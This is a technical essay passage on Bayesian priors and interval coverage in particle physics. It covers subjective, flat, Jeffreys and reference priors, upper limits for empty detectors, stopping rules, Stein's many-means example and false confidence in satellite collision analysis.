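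Harrison Prosper, another particle physicist, argues in *Bayesian Analysis* that frequentists depend on belief as well. Under Bernoulli's theorem, if the probability of success is the same in every trial, the share of successes will approach that probability, with probability one. The theorem is often cited as proof that frequencies settle down to probabilities, but Prosper thinks we cannot use it to define probability because it already contains the word. He adds that nobody repeats a large experiment, so the repetitions behind a confidence level are imaginary, and physicists who imagine different repetitions may get different levels. He concludes that we must choose between two subjective theories.

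Confidence intervals do require a model of how the data vary, but Bayesian intervals require both a model and a prior. Physicists can test much of the model with calibration runs, but they have no such test for a prior about a constant of nature.

Some frequentists accept subjective priors for making decisions. In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins develop confidence intervals for experiments that record few or no events, but they say that Bayesian reasoning with a subjective prior is "probably how many scientists do (and should) think" when deciding what to do. Cousins adds in his lectures that belief alone does not determine a decision. Someone who is 99% sure of a theory still has to weigh the consequences of being wrong before issuing a press release.

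D'Agostini saw the difference between belief and decision in 1997, when two teams at the HERA collider in Hamburg counted more violent collisions than expected. An excess that large would have occurred about 1% of the time without any new physics, and official statements encouraged the press to report that scientists were almost sure of a discovery. D'Agostini asked colleagues whether they would bet on it, and most refused even at 1 to 1 odds. They still wanted to publish, because they might share a Nobel Prize and had almost nothing to lose. The excess turned out to be a false alarm.

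For publishing numerical results, however, Feldman and Cousins prefer confidence intervals. They consider the meaning of Bayesian intervals with uniform priors "vague at best", because such an interval may match neither a typical scientist's belief nor a confidence interval.

### When nobody holds the prior

Cousins asks how we should interpret a posterior if the prior is not our own belief, and whether "any of the glow of coherence" remains. The betting argument applies to people who bet at their own odds. Analysts who choose a prior for convenience get odds that are consistent with one another, but they might not accept bets at those odds. They can still truthfully say that anyone who did hold this prior should now be 95% sure that θ lies in the interval. How useful that is depends on whether anyone's beliefs are close to the prior.

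Nobody literally believes a flat prior on the whole line. Any finite range is a negligible part of the line, so a person who held this prior would bet at any odds that θ is more than a million units from zero. But the flat prior may still closely approximate the interval from a real belief. Suppose someone's real belief is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. After a reading of 5 with standard deviation 1, their 95% interval is 3.00 to 6.90, while the flat prior gave 3.04 to 6.96.

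D'Agostini recommends flat priors in routine measurements for this reason. He suggests calculating the result with a flat prior and then asking whether it surprises you. If it does, you had knowledge that you left out, and it belongs in the prior. But an analyst could keep adjusting the prior until the result looked right. Cousins quotes the Bayesian statistician Jim Berger, who calls this kind of analysis "pseudo-Bayes" and says that it needs some other form of validation.

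The approximation fails when the data are weak. D'Agostini imagines a physicist who looks for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, using a one-square-metre detector for one day. If the physicist finds none and uses a flat prior for the rate r, the posterior is e^(−r), which gives a 95% upper limit of 3 monopoles per square metre per day. Detectors of about 1,000 square metres have run for years without a convincing signal, so no physicist would accept a bet at 19 to 1 that the rate is above this limit. The 95% is calculated correctly from the flat prior, but it doesn't represent what any physicist believes.

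Prosper himself used a convenient prior when he and his colleagues estimated how many of the Sun's neutrinos survive to reach Earth. For the eight solar sources, the prior came from the predictions of solar theory and their stated uncertainties. For the 12 numbers describing survival at different energies, the team knew very little and chose a uniform prior "as a matter of convention". Prosper says that other plausible choices made little difference. This is a good defence of the result, but it relies on the result being insensitive to the prior, so it would work just as well if nobody believed the prior.

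*Objections to Bayesian statistics* (Gelman, 2008) collects complaints like these. Andrew Gelman is a Bayesian, but he wrote much of the article in the voice of an imaginary opponent, who finds it suspicious that the prior Bayesians call right is always one of a few curves that make the mathematics easy.

An analyst who wants to avoid convenient priors has to turn vague expectations into an exact curve. D'Agostini's example is the typical error of a ruler. You might expect about 1 mm, find 0.5 or 2 mm unsurprising, and rule out 10 cm. A bell curve in the logarithm of the error describes these expectations well enough. He doubts that experimenters would do the integrals each time, and suggests that experts could sometimes skip Bayes' theorem and state a range directly. He would not worry about an error of 20% or even 50% in the stated uncertainty.

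That may be acceptable for a ruler, but describing beliefs about hundreds of parameters is much harder. Michael Goldstein, a leading subjective Bayesian whom Cousins quotes, warns that such descriptions may contain "a lot of arbitrariness". Even for a single event, someone might pay at most £4 for a ticket worth £10 if the event happens, yet refuse to sell it for less than £6. De Finetti's rules require the same price for buying and selling, although other statisticians allow a range and work with a set of priors.

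### Leaving the prior to the reader

Readers may also have their own beliefs. Gelman's imaginary opponent asks why anyone should believe another person's prior, but a published credible interval can mislead even readers who share the prior. The experimenter described earlier expected θ to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and got an interval of 1.11 to 3.89 after a reading of 5. If a reader with the same prior treats the published result, 2.5 ± 0.71, as a new measurement, the reader counts the prior twice and gets an interval of 0.54 to 2.80.

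If the experimenter publishes the prior along with the posterior, the reader can divide the posterior by the prior to recover the likelihood, but publishing the likelihood directly is easier. Fraser recommends keeping priors based on personal belief or expert opinion separate from the data analysis. Researchers could record them alongside a confidence interval, and users could combine the two if they wished.

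D'Agostini gives similar advice for searches at the limit of what an experiment can detect, although he disagrees with Fraser about almost everything else. He suggests publishing the likelihood of each rate r divided by the likelihood of a rate of zero. If the experiment expects b background events and sees x events, this ratio is

R(r) = e^(−r) × (1 + r/b)^x

Suppose an experiment has an expected background of one event and records five. A flat prior gives a posterior that peaks at r = 4, which looks like a convincing signal, while a prior proportional to 1/r puts all the probability next to zero. R does not depend on the prior. At r = 4 it is 57, so the data are 57 times as probable with that signal as with none. A reader who gave that signal a 1% chance beforehand, and no signal 99%, should now give it 37%, while one who began at even odds should now give it 98%.

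Readers combine independent experiments by multiplying the R values. Experimenters who need an upper limit can quote, for example, the rate at which R falls to 0.05. D'Agostini insists that nobody should call this a 95% probability limit. With no events and no background, the limit is again 3, but it is no longer a statement about anyone's belief.

Physicists agreed at a CERN workshop in 2000 that they should publish likelihoods. Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues (2021), in *Publishing statistical models*, argue that physicists should go further and publish the full model. A likelihood is enough for a Bayesian reader, but frequentists often need the probabilities of results that did not occur.

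The full model also helps with nuisance parameters, such as the calibration of a detector, which affect the data but are not what the experiment is meant to measure. A Bayesian team may use its calibration data to form a prior for these parameters and then average over them. Readers who receive only the average cannot remove that prior. If the team publishes the calibration data as part of the model, readers can use their own priors for these parameters too.

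In *HS3*, Burgard, Schulz and colleagues (2026) report that particle physicists now publish likelihoods routinely, but in several formats that depend on different software. They propose a common format. They also say that some physicists had feared outsiders would misuse the likelihoods and announce false discoveries, but that this did not happen.

This is a good remedy for the problem of whose prior to report, but readers who want a probability for θ still have to choose a prior. Models from the Large Hadron Collider can have thousands of nuisance parameters, so a reader who wants to supply every prior has the problem that Goldstein described.

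### Experiments that stop at a convenient time

Frequentists also object that subjective intervals allow experimental designs they would call biased. Neyman's theory rules out a design if its intervals contain the true value too rarely, whereas coherence requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other.

Suppose an experimenter takes readings one at a time, each with standard deviation 1, and calculates a 95% interval from a flat prior after each. The experimenter stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, or after 100 readings. If θ is zero, the final interval will exclude it in about 37% of repetitions rather than 5%. With no limit on the number of readings, this will eventually happen in every repetition. The posterior doesn't change to reflect this, because the decision to stop depends only on the readings and so adds no factor involving θ to the likelihood.

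A subjective Bayesian can reply that the trouble comes from the prior. People who hold a smooth prior consider it practically impossible that θ is exactly zero. If the true values follow their prior, 95% of their intervals will contain the true value under any such stopping rule. People who think θ might be exactly zero should give that value its own probability. If they give it 50% and θ is in fact zero, the chance that their probability for zero ever drops to 5% is at most 1 in 19.

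This reply is strong for someone who really holds the prior. It does not help readers when the experimenter has used a flat prior out of habit and stopped the experiment at a convenient time. Those readers need to know the stopping rule or have a prior of their own.

Gelman's imaginary opponent makes a similar complaint that Bayesian decision theory treats random allocation in experiments as inefficient. A doctor who feels sure that two groups of patients are alike can coherently choose which group gets a new drug, but random allocation protects readers of the study who do not share that confidence.

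### Priors as assumptions that can fail

Gelman does not think a prior has to be a belief. The statistician Larry Wasserman had described Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, without any guarantee about frequencies. Gelman replied on his blog that priors are "no more subjective than the logistic regressions and normal distributions" in frequentist textbooks. Statisticians choose those models by judgement too, and they base some priors on data. Wasserman answered that he only meant "non-frequency" by "subjective".

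Gelman considers the prior part of the model, so we can check it against the data. For the experimenter who expected θ to be near zero, the prior and the instrument's known error together predict readings centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.41. A reading of 5 is more than 3.5 standard deviations from zero, and readings at least that far away should occur in about one experiment in 2,500. Something is wrong with the prior or the model of the instrument, although the check does not show which. The interval of 1.11 to 3.89 does not reveal the problem.

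A strict subjectivist who held that prior would accept the interval and attribute the reading to bad luck. Someone who regards the prior as an assumption can replace it, as a physicist would replace a curve that did not fit. But the data have then influenced the prior as well as the likelihood, so the betting argument no longer applies to the result.

Such checks also have limits. A flat prior on the whole line does not predict any particular range of readings, so no reading can count against it. In the monopole search, one physicist might expect around one monopole in a thousand days and another around one in a billion days. Both would expect a one-day search to find nothing, which is what happened. The check cannot distinguish between the two priors, even though their upper limits would differ by a factor of about a million.

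## Default priors and the choice of scale

The two physicists in the monopole search would report limits about a million times apart, and their one-day run could not show whose prior was better. Many statisticians avoid this kind of disagreement by taking the prior from a formal rule, so that everyone who applies the rule to the same experiment gets the same answer. People who use such a default prior mostly hope it will affect the result as little as possible.

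### An empty detector

Suppose a detector looks for a rare process for a year and records nothing. No other process can trigger it, so there is no background. Let μ be the number of events that such a run would record on average. The actual number n follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, so the probability of n is μⁿe^(−μ)/n!. Setting n = 0 gives the likelihood, e^(−μ). A physicist wants a 90% upper limit on μ, meaning a value below which μ lies with 90% posterior probability.

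With a prior flat in μ, the posterior is also e^(−μ), as in the monopole search. The probability that μ is below u is 1 − e^(−u), which reaches 90% at u = 2.30.

Now suppose that the process depends on the mass m of a particle, and that the expected count μ grows as m². A colleague who works with the mass chooses a prior that is flat in m. Because m is proportional to √μ, this prior is proportional to 1/√μ on the μ scale. The posterior is then proportional to e^(−μ)/√μ, and the limit drops to 1.35. The colleague is 97% sure that μ is below 2.30, while the first physicist is only 74% sure that it is below 1.35.

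A third physicist does not know even the order of magnitude of μ and chooses a prior flat in log μ, which gives every factor of ten the same weight. Feldman and Cousins note that this prior, proportional to 1/μ, is common in the statistics literature for quantities that cannot be negative. But here the posterior is e^(−μ)/μ, and each factor of ten closer to zero adds about 2.3 to its total mass. The total is therefore infinite, and no constant c can scale it to one.

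| Prior flat in | Prior as a function of μ | 90% upper limit on μ |
|---|---|---|
| μ² | μ | 3.89 |
| μ | constant | 2.30 |
| √μ (or the mass) | 1/√μ | 1.35 |
| log μ | 1/μ | none |

The data are the same in every row. With other powers of μ we could get any positive limit we liked.

The third physicist might try to fix the calculation by ruling out values of μ below a tiny cutoff. The limit is then 0.18 if the cutoff is one in a million, and 0.04 if it is one in a trillion. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, warn against this fix because the result depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

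Flat priors can fail in the same way. At the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, physicists often used a flat prior for the rate at which collisions produced a new particle, and a bell curve cut off at zero for the share of those particles that the detector would catch. According to Cousins, Luc Demortier showed in 2002 that the resulting integral was infinite. The bell curve leaves some probability that the detector catches almost nothing, in which case even an enormous production rate would go unnoticed. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010), in *Reference priors for high energy physics*, explain that computers often concealed the problem because numerical integration has to stop at a finite limit.

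### Jeffreys' rule

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule for choosing a prior that gives the same answer on every scale:

π(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[−d²/dθ² log f(y; θ)]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the average over all the data the experiment might produce if θ were the true value. I(θ), called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the likelihood peaks on average, and so how precisely the experiment can measure a parameter near θ.

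For the detector, log f is n log μ − μ − log n!, and its second derivative is −n/μ². The average of n is μ, so I(μ) = μ/μ² = 1/μ. The Jeffreys prior is therefore 1/√μ, and the limit is 1.35.

The rule gives the same prior whichever scale we use because I(θ) is also the average squared slope of log f. If we replace θ with φ, the chain rule multiplies the slope by dθ/dφ. That multiplies I by (dθ/dφ)² and √I by |dθ/dφ|, which is how a density changes between scales. We can check this with the mass m, choosing units so that μ = m². Minus the second derivative of log f with respect to m is 2n/m² + 2, and its average is 4 for every m. The rule therefore gives a flat prior for the mass, which is again 1/√μ on the μ scale.

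Jeffreys' rule therefore makes the prior flat on one particular scale, the one on which the experiment is equally precise everywhere. For counts, this is the square-root scale. A count of around 100 is typically off by 10, and a count of around 10,000 by 100, but the square roots of both counts are off by about half a unit. A reading with a fixed bell-curve error is equally precise everywhere on its original scale, so the rule gives the flat prior behind 5 ± 1.96. For the two decay times in the earlier example, the rule gives the factors of 1/τ and 1/λ that made the answers on the two scales agree.

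Jeffreys' rule works much less well with several parameters. Berger and colleagues give an example with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The rule in effect adds half an observation to every category. The category with two observations then has an estimated share of 2.5/503, or 0.5%, because the 998 empty categories outweigh the data. Berger and colleagues say they know of no example with several parameters in which anyone has shown the rule to be satisfactory. Jeffreys himself abandoned it when estimating a mean and a standard deviation together.

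### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed a more general method in 1979. The idea is to choose the prior that leaves the most for the data to add. For any prior, we can measure how far the data move us from prior to posterior:

D = ∫ π(θ | y) log[π(θ | y) / π(θ)] dθ

The expected gain in information is the average of D over the data that the prior and the model predict. A prior that puts all its mass on one value has an expected gain of zero, because no data can change it. The prior with the largest expected gain is at the other extreme.

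For a single run of the experiment, that prior usually consists of a few isolated values, which is no use for a continuous quantity. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and letting k grow. For large k, in well-behaved problems with one parameter, the expected gain is approximately

½ log(k/2πe) + ∫ π(θ) log[√I(θ) / π(θ)] dθ

The first term is the same for every prior, and the second is largest when π(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys' rule again. The reference prior for the empty detector is therefore 1/√μ, which gives a limit of 1.35.

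The two methods differ when there are several parameters. The user of a reference prior must choose a parameter of interest, and the method then deals with the others in turn. In the example with 1,000 categories, if the parameter of interest is the share of one category, the reference prior adds half an observation to that category and half an observation to all the others combined. The estimated share is then 2.5/4, or 62.5%, close to the observed two thirds.

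### Whether a prior can express ignorance

Jeffreys thought a prior could describe a complete lack of knowledge. He wrote that such a prior is "merely the formal statement of that ignorance" (quoted in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, 2008).

Feldman and Cousins consider the search for a non-informative prior "misguided". They argue that the real strength of Bayesian inference is its ability to use information, and that it has no such advantage when there is no information to use.

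The empty detector example shows how hard it is to express ignorance as a prior. A person who knows nothing about μ also knows nothing about √μ, but no prior is flat in both. If we know only that μ is between 0 and 100, the flat prior gives a 1% chance that μ is below 1, while the Jeffreys prior, which is flat in √μ, gives 10%. These are different opinions about how rare the process is, and someone who knows only the range of μ has no reason to hold either.

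The same difficulty arises without a continuous scale. Someone who knows nothing about three rival hypotheses might give each a probability of one third. The first two together then have twice the probability of the third, which is a firm statement. *"Additivity" versus "Maxitivity" at the heart of the paradoxical and efficient nature of Statistics* (2010) uses this example, which goes back to Glenn Shafer, as evidence that ordinary probabilities cannot express ignorance.

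The leading defenders of default priors now agree with this objection. Bernardo said in a dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla, *Non-informative priors do not exist* (1997), that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". He and Adrian Smith had already written in their textbook that no objective prior represents ignorance. If so, default priors have to be justified on grounds other than representing ignorance.

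### Defaults as conventions

Demortier and colleagues compare a default prior to the standards for length and weight. No unit of length is the correct one, but people benefit from agreeing on one. Berger, Bernardo and Sun similarly write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity", and that statisticians can at best find priors that work well and agree to use them. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo proposes reference priors as standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of belief.

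The comparison with length is only partly right. A reader can convert feet into metres without further information, but needs the likelihood to convert a 90% limit of 1.35, obtained with a prior proportional to 1/√μ, into the limit for another prior. A shared convention still makes results easier to compare, because if two experiments use the same prior, any difference between their limits comes from the experiments.

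James Berger also defends default priors on practical grounds. He once worked on a study of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, some of which had almost no data. For those, the team asked engineers for their beliefs, but the engineers' priors almost never overlapped. The team used default priors for most of the other parameters, partly because the study was relevant to government regulation and the car industry needed an analysis that looked as objective as possible. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), Berger concludes that statisticians should trust formal default priors but be wary of casual ones, such as a flat prior on whatever scale is convenient.

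Berger wants people to judge default priors by their results. One of his examples is a medical version of the tagged-jets problem. A psychiatrist wanted to know the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. This depends on three inputs, each of which had to be estimated from a sample: the share of people who have the disease, and the rates of positive tests among the sick and the healthy. Berger suggested a Jeffreys prior for each input. In simulations with samples of 20, the 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. An older method based on log odds missed between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time, and its intervals were longer on average.

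This is good evidence for that use of the Jeffreys prior, but the same prior does badly by this standard with the empty detector. If μ is really 1.4, the detector records nothing in 25% of runs, and the 90% limit of 1.35 is then too low every time. The flat prior's limits are too low in at most 10% of runs, whatever the value of μ. Cousins says that particle physicists use a flat prior for upper limits on counts for this kind of frequentist reason, although it is not the default that objective Bayesians recommend. When results decide which prior to use, long-run error rates are doing much of the work that Bayes' theorem was supposed to do. (Some statisticians go further and construct matching priors for this purpose.)

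Choosing a default prior also requires a standard rule, and there are many to choose from. *Multivariate subjective fiducial inference* (2018) argues that results generally depend heavily on the rule chosen, even in large samples, and that there is no consensus on the best one. This is too strong for simple counts, since after 100 events, priors that are flat in μ, √μ and log μ give 90% limits of 114.1, 113.5 and 113.0. But the complaint is fair for problems with many parameters, such as the one with 1,000 categories. Berger admits that the number of competing priors can bewilder users, and says that the reference prior, with some attention to error rates, usually turns out to be the best choice.

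### Checking other priors

Bernardo sees default priors as one part of a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst tries several priors and reports how much the answer changes. Demortier and colleagues say that physicists should treat results from small samples as preliminary until they have done this analysis. If the limit changes a lot with the prior, the experiment may need more data.

For the empty detector, such a check is more informative than any single limit. A reader who sees both 1.35 and 2.30 learns that the data make large values of μ unlikely but do not determine where the limit should be. But the check does not show which priors to include. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) repeats Berger's advice to look at the "reasonable" non-informative priors. If a prior proportional to 1/μ is reasonable, there may be no limit. If we exclude it because it gives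 no limit, we are choosing the prior by looking at the result.

J. K. Ghosh, commenting on the dialogue, imagined readings that are exactly zero half the time and otherwise follow a bell curve centred on θ. If every reading is zero, the reference posterior for θ has infinite mass. Bernardo replied that it should, since those readings contain no information about θ. That is a good answer to Ghosh, but it would not work for the prior 1/μ in the detector example, because an empty run does contain information about μ. If μ were 5, an empty run would happen less than 1% of the time.

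In a 2006 blog post, Andrew Gelman agreed with much of Berger's article but preferred to avoid such priors, using vague priors with finite mass and checking the model against the data. Finite mass guarantees a posterior, but the choice of prior can still cause problems. For example, a prior that follows 1/μ from one in a trillion up to some large value, and is zero elsewhere, has finite mass but still gives a limit near 0.04.

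### The same data from different experiments

Jeffreys and reference priors come from the model of the experiment, not from what anyone knows about the parameter. If an instrument measures a mass with normally distributed error of fixed variance, the Jeffreys prior is flat in the mass. If another instrument measures the square of the mass with that kind of error, the prior is flat in the square. Dennis Lindley, another commentator on the dialogue, objected that two statisticians with the same knowledge and the same question might have to use different priors only because their equipment differed.

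Suppose the empty run came from a detector with an expected background of three events. A total of zero means there was no signal and no background, so the likelihood is still proportional to e^(−μ). But the Jeffreys prior is now 1/√(μ + 3), which raises the limit from 1.35 to 2.08 even though we have learned nothing different about μ.

The rule for when to stop collecting data can have a similar effect. One team decides to run its detector for a year and records one event. Another decides to run until the first event, which arrives after exactly a year. Both likelihoods are proportional to λe^(−λ), where λ is the yearly rate. Jeffreys' rule gives the first team a prior of 1/√λ and a 90% upper limit of 3.13, and the second team a prior of 1/λ and a limit of 2.30.

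Subjective Bayesians regard this as a serious error because they accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains everything an experiment reveals about a parameter. Berger replies that objectivity only makes sense relative to a frame of reference, and that the statistical model is the natural one. He adds that violations of the principle tend to be "extremely minor" in practice. The two teams' limits would differ by less than half a percent with 100 events, but with one event the first team's limit is 36% higher.

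### Changing the parameter of interest

Reference priors also depend on which parameter is of interest. Suppose two readings come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is of interest, the reference prior for μ and σ is 1/σ. If the ratio θ = μ/σ is of interest, the reference prior for θ and σ is 1/(σ√(1 + θ²/2)).

Bernardo needed two priors because of a problem that Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid found in 1972. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior for the ratio depends on the data only through t, a number proportional to the average reading divided by the measured spread. The probability of each value of t depends only on the ratio, so someone who knows only t should be able to reach the same posterior from some prior for the ratio, but no such prior exists. Statisticians call this a marginalisation paradox. Priors with finite mass cannot produce it, and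 the second reference prior avoids it in this example.

But the remedy creates another inconsistency. Suppose the two readings are 1 and 3. The first prior gives a 15% probability that the mean is below zero, and the second gives an 8% probability that the ratio is below zero. Since σ is positive, the ratio is below zero exactly when the mean is, so the two priors give different probabilities for the same event.

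Dawid made this kind of objection in his comment on the dialogue, concluding that reference posteriors, taken together, do not obey the ordinary rules of probability, and that no theory with such priors "can truly be called Bayesian". Bernardo answered that his priors were never meant to describe one person's beliefs. Each reference posterior is the answer to a "what if" question about what we could conclude if our prior beliefs let the data dominate as much as possible for one particular quantity. The answer can therefore change with the quantity chosen.

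That reply removes the contradiction, but it also changes what the 90% in a published limit means. It is no longer the probability anyone should assign to μ being below the limit, and Bernardo said in the same dialogue that he would not always bet at those odds.

Lindley was willing to accept reference priors as a temporary substitute, because people have no good methods for stating their beliefs about many parameters at once. He wrote that if he were giving out grants, he would rather fund research into such methods than into default priors. Tony O'Hagan, also a subjective Bayesian, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy" in *Science, subjectivity and software* (2006), though he said he had deliberately chosen dramatic words.

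## How often the intervals contain the true value

We can count how often a prior's intervals contain the true value, however we interpret the prior. The result depends on whether we average over many true values or look at one true value at a time.

### Right on average

Suppose the true values follow the prior. We draw θ from π(θ), draw data y from the model, calculate the 95% credible interval, and repeat this many times. What share of the intervals contain their θ?

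If we group the repetitions by their data, the values of θ within each group follow the posterior. The interval holds 95% of the posterior by construction, so the share is 95% in every group and therefore overall. If we group the same repetitions by θ instead, the share within each group is the coverage at that θ. Both groupings must give the same total, so

∫ coverage(θ) π(θ) dθ = 0.95

This fixes only the average. Coverage can be well below 95% at some true values if it is higher at others.

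Take the experimenter who expected θ to be near zero and used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one reading of standard deviation 1, the interval is y/2 ± 1.39. It contains θ when y lies between 2θ − 2.77 and 2θ + 2.77. Readings have mean θ, so the coverage is

Φ(θ + 2.77) − Φ(θ − 2.77)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x.

| True value θ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
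|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 11% |

Under this prior, only about 5% of true values are more than 2 away from zero, so the low coverage there has little effect on the average. The extra coverage near zero makes up for it.

The percentage of statements that Fraser's imaginary oracle would find correct is an average of the coverages in the table, weighted by how often each true value occurs. It fell to 62% in the earlier example because the true values were spread three times as widely as the prior assumes, which put half of them more than 2 away from zero. If the true values are spread half as widely as the prior assumes, the percentage rises to 98.7%, so a wrong prior does not always lead to too many errors. But if the true value is 3 in every problem, the percentage is 41%. The percentage for the confidence interval does not depend on the weights, because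 its coverage is the same at every θ.

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, prove that a method whose error rate stays within its limit at every parameter value also stays within it on average, whatever distribution the true values come from. A method that stays within the limit on average can still exceed it at some values. They add that researchers can check a model of the data with standard diagnostics, but seldom have a reliable way to check where the true values came from.

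### A quantity that cannot be negative

In this example the low coverage came from a prior that expressed a definite opinion. Fraser shows that flat priors can fail too. In one of his examples, a reading y measures θ with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and physical theory rules out negative values of θ. θ might be the strength of a signal from a new particle, which is zero if the particle does not exist. With a prior that is flat for θ ≥ 0, the posterior is a bell curve centred on y, with the part below zero removed and the rest scaled up.

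Suppose a physicist wants a lower bound that θ exceeds with 95% probability. After a reading of 1, the bound is 0.16. After a reading of −1, which is no evidence of a signal, it is still 0.03. The bound is always above zero because the whole posterior is above zero and its lowest 5% must cover a range of values. So if θ is zero, it is below the bound in every repetition, and the bound's coverage is 0%.

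Coverage rises quickly as θ moves away from the boundary. It is 67% at θ = 0.1, 92% at 0.5 and 94.5% at 1, but it never reaches 95%. The ordinary confidence bound, y − 1.64, has 95% coverage everywhere. For small readings, this bound is negative and so does not rule out zero.

A 95% Bayesian upper bound is wrong in fewer than 5% of repetitions, whatever the value of θ. If θ is zero, it is never wrong, because the bound is always above zero. After a reading of −2, the Bayesian bound is 1.05, while the confidence bound, y + 1.64, is −0.36, which excludes every possible value of θ. A physicist can therefore safely use a flat prior to limit how large a signal could be, but not to claim that a signal exists.

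Robert was unmoved by this example, writing that he was "quite happy" with a procedure that accounts for the fact that θ cannot be negative. The 0% coverage occurs only at θ = 0, which has zero probability under the flat prior, so it does not affect the coverage averaged over that prior. As with the stopping rules discussed earlier, people who think θ might be exactly zero should give that value a positive prior probability. But physicists searching for a particle usually take that possibility seriously, so the flat prior does not describe their beliefs.

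The 0% also depends on using a one-sided bound. Roe and Woodroofe, in *Setting Confidence Belts*, take the shortest 90% interval from the same posterior. This interval starts at zero whenever the reading is below 1.34, so if θ is zero, the interval contains it in 91% of repetitions. They calculate that its coverage never falls below about 86%. In a counting experiment with an expected background of three events, the coverage runs from about 86% to 96.6%. They also find that slightly raising some of the upper limits brings the coverage in the normal example up to 90% everywhere.

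Roe and Woodroofe also give a frequentist argument for the unmodified interval. If the reading is x, the error was at most x, because a larger error would make θ negative. Among repetitions with errors of at most x, exactly 90% have errors in the range the interval allows for.

Fraser would not accept this solution. He thinks an interval should leave equal, or at least stated, amounts of probability outside it on each side, and he blames the use of intervals with a varying split for the mishandling of new-particle detection. His objection is reasonable when the purpose is to announce a discovery. When the purpose is to report a range, the shortest interval contains the true value nearly as often as stated.

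### Distances and sums of squares

Fraser's other main example has two unknown quantities, θ₁ and θ₂, each measured once with a standard deviation of 1. We want to know the distance of the point (θ₁, θ₂) from the origin, ρ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²). Flat priors give intervals with exactly 95% coverage for θ₁ and θ₂ separately, but not for ρ.

On average, random errors make the measured squared distance y₁² + y₂² larger than the true squared distance ρ² by 2, because each squared error adds 1. Subtracting 2 would therefore give a sensible estimate of ρ². But the posterior for the true point is centered on the measured point and has the same spread as the errors, so the posterior mean of ρ² is y₁² + y₂² + 2, which is too high by 4 on average. Fraser found that the posterior lower bounds for the distance are correct less often than their stated probability, whatever the true distance.

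He attributes this to the curvature of the circle formed by points at a given distance. For a quantity such as θ₁ + θ₂, positive and negative errors cancel on average, and the Bayesian and confidence intervals are the same.

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives a numerical example in which each error has a standard deviation of 2.5, the true distance is 1.99 and the measured distance is 5.00. The 90% credible interval is 2.01 to 9.57, which just misses the true distance, and the confidence interval is 0 to 8.63, which contains it. One miss proves little, but the credible interval is higher than the confidence interval at both ends, as expected from the argument about squared errors.

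The error grows with the number of quantities. In 1959 Charles Stein published an example with many means. Suppose we measure 100 means once each, with a standard deviation of 1, and the squares of the true means add up to 100. The measurement errors add another 100 on average, so the squared readings add up to about 200. With flat priors, the posterior for the true sum of squares adds 100 again, so it is centred near 300. Its standard deviation is about 32, which puts the true value more than six standard deviations below the centre. The 95% credible interval would include 100 only if the squared readings added up to less than about 36, which would happen less than once in a billion repeats. When the squared readings add up to 200, a confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 150.

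Each of the 100 separate intervals still has 95% coverage. But a prior that is flat in each mean is far from neutral about all of them together. The volume within a distance L of the origin is proportional to L¹⁰⁰, so this prior gives distances between 10 and 20 about 10³⁰ times as much weight as distances below 10.

A Bayesian can avoid the problem by choosing a different prior. If the distance is the parameter of interest, the reference prior is flat in the distance, and the posterior for the sum of squares is centred near the true value of 100. But this prior pulls the estimate of every mean about halfway towards zero. If one of the true means is 10 and the rest are zero, the interval for that mean is centred near 5 and almost always misses the true value. No single prior gives reliable intervals for both the separate means and their sum of squares. Subjective Bayesians, who want one prior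 for all questions, would have to say which kinds of error they consider unlikely.

*Frasian Inference* (Wasserman, 2011) argues that coverage can be much worse in problems with very many or infinitely many unknowns. One example is estimating a whole distribution, meaning the share of a population that lies below each value x. The usual Bayesian method uses a Dirichlet process prior, which treats an initial guess at the distribution as a certain number of extra observations. Wasserman says that in general the lowest coverage of the resulting 95% band, over all possible true distributions, is zero.

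For example, suppose the guess counts as 20 observations and puts practically the whole population below 50, when in fact everyone is above 50. After 100 real observations, all above 50, the posterior still puts the share below 50 at 20/120, or 17%. The 95% band extends about 12 percentage points either way, so it misses the true share of zero every time. A standard confidence band, which is the observed share at or below each x plus or minus 13.6 points, is slightly wider but has at least 95% coverage for any distribution.

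### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) discuss a practical case of the distance problem in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Satellite operators track objects that are about to pass close to each other and calculate the probability that they will collide. The tracking errors act like the errors in y₁ and y₂, and the objects collide if the true distance between them at closest approach is less than their combined radius.

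If the tracking uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the highest possible calculated collision probability is 1 − e^(−1/200), or 0.5%, reached only when the best estimate is a head-on collision. Operators will therefore always be at least 99.5% sure of safety, even if the satellites are about to collide. With worse tracking data the maximum is lower, so poor data make the satellites appear safer. Ratios this large are common because satellites measure metres across and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

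Balch and colleagues prove that this kind of problem, which they call false confidence, affects every method that turns data into a posterior with a bounded density. For any true value θ, any posterior probability below 100%, and any frequency below 100%, there is a set of values that does not contain θ but receives at least that probability at least that often.

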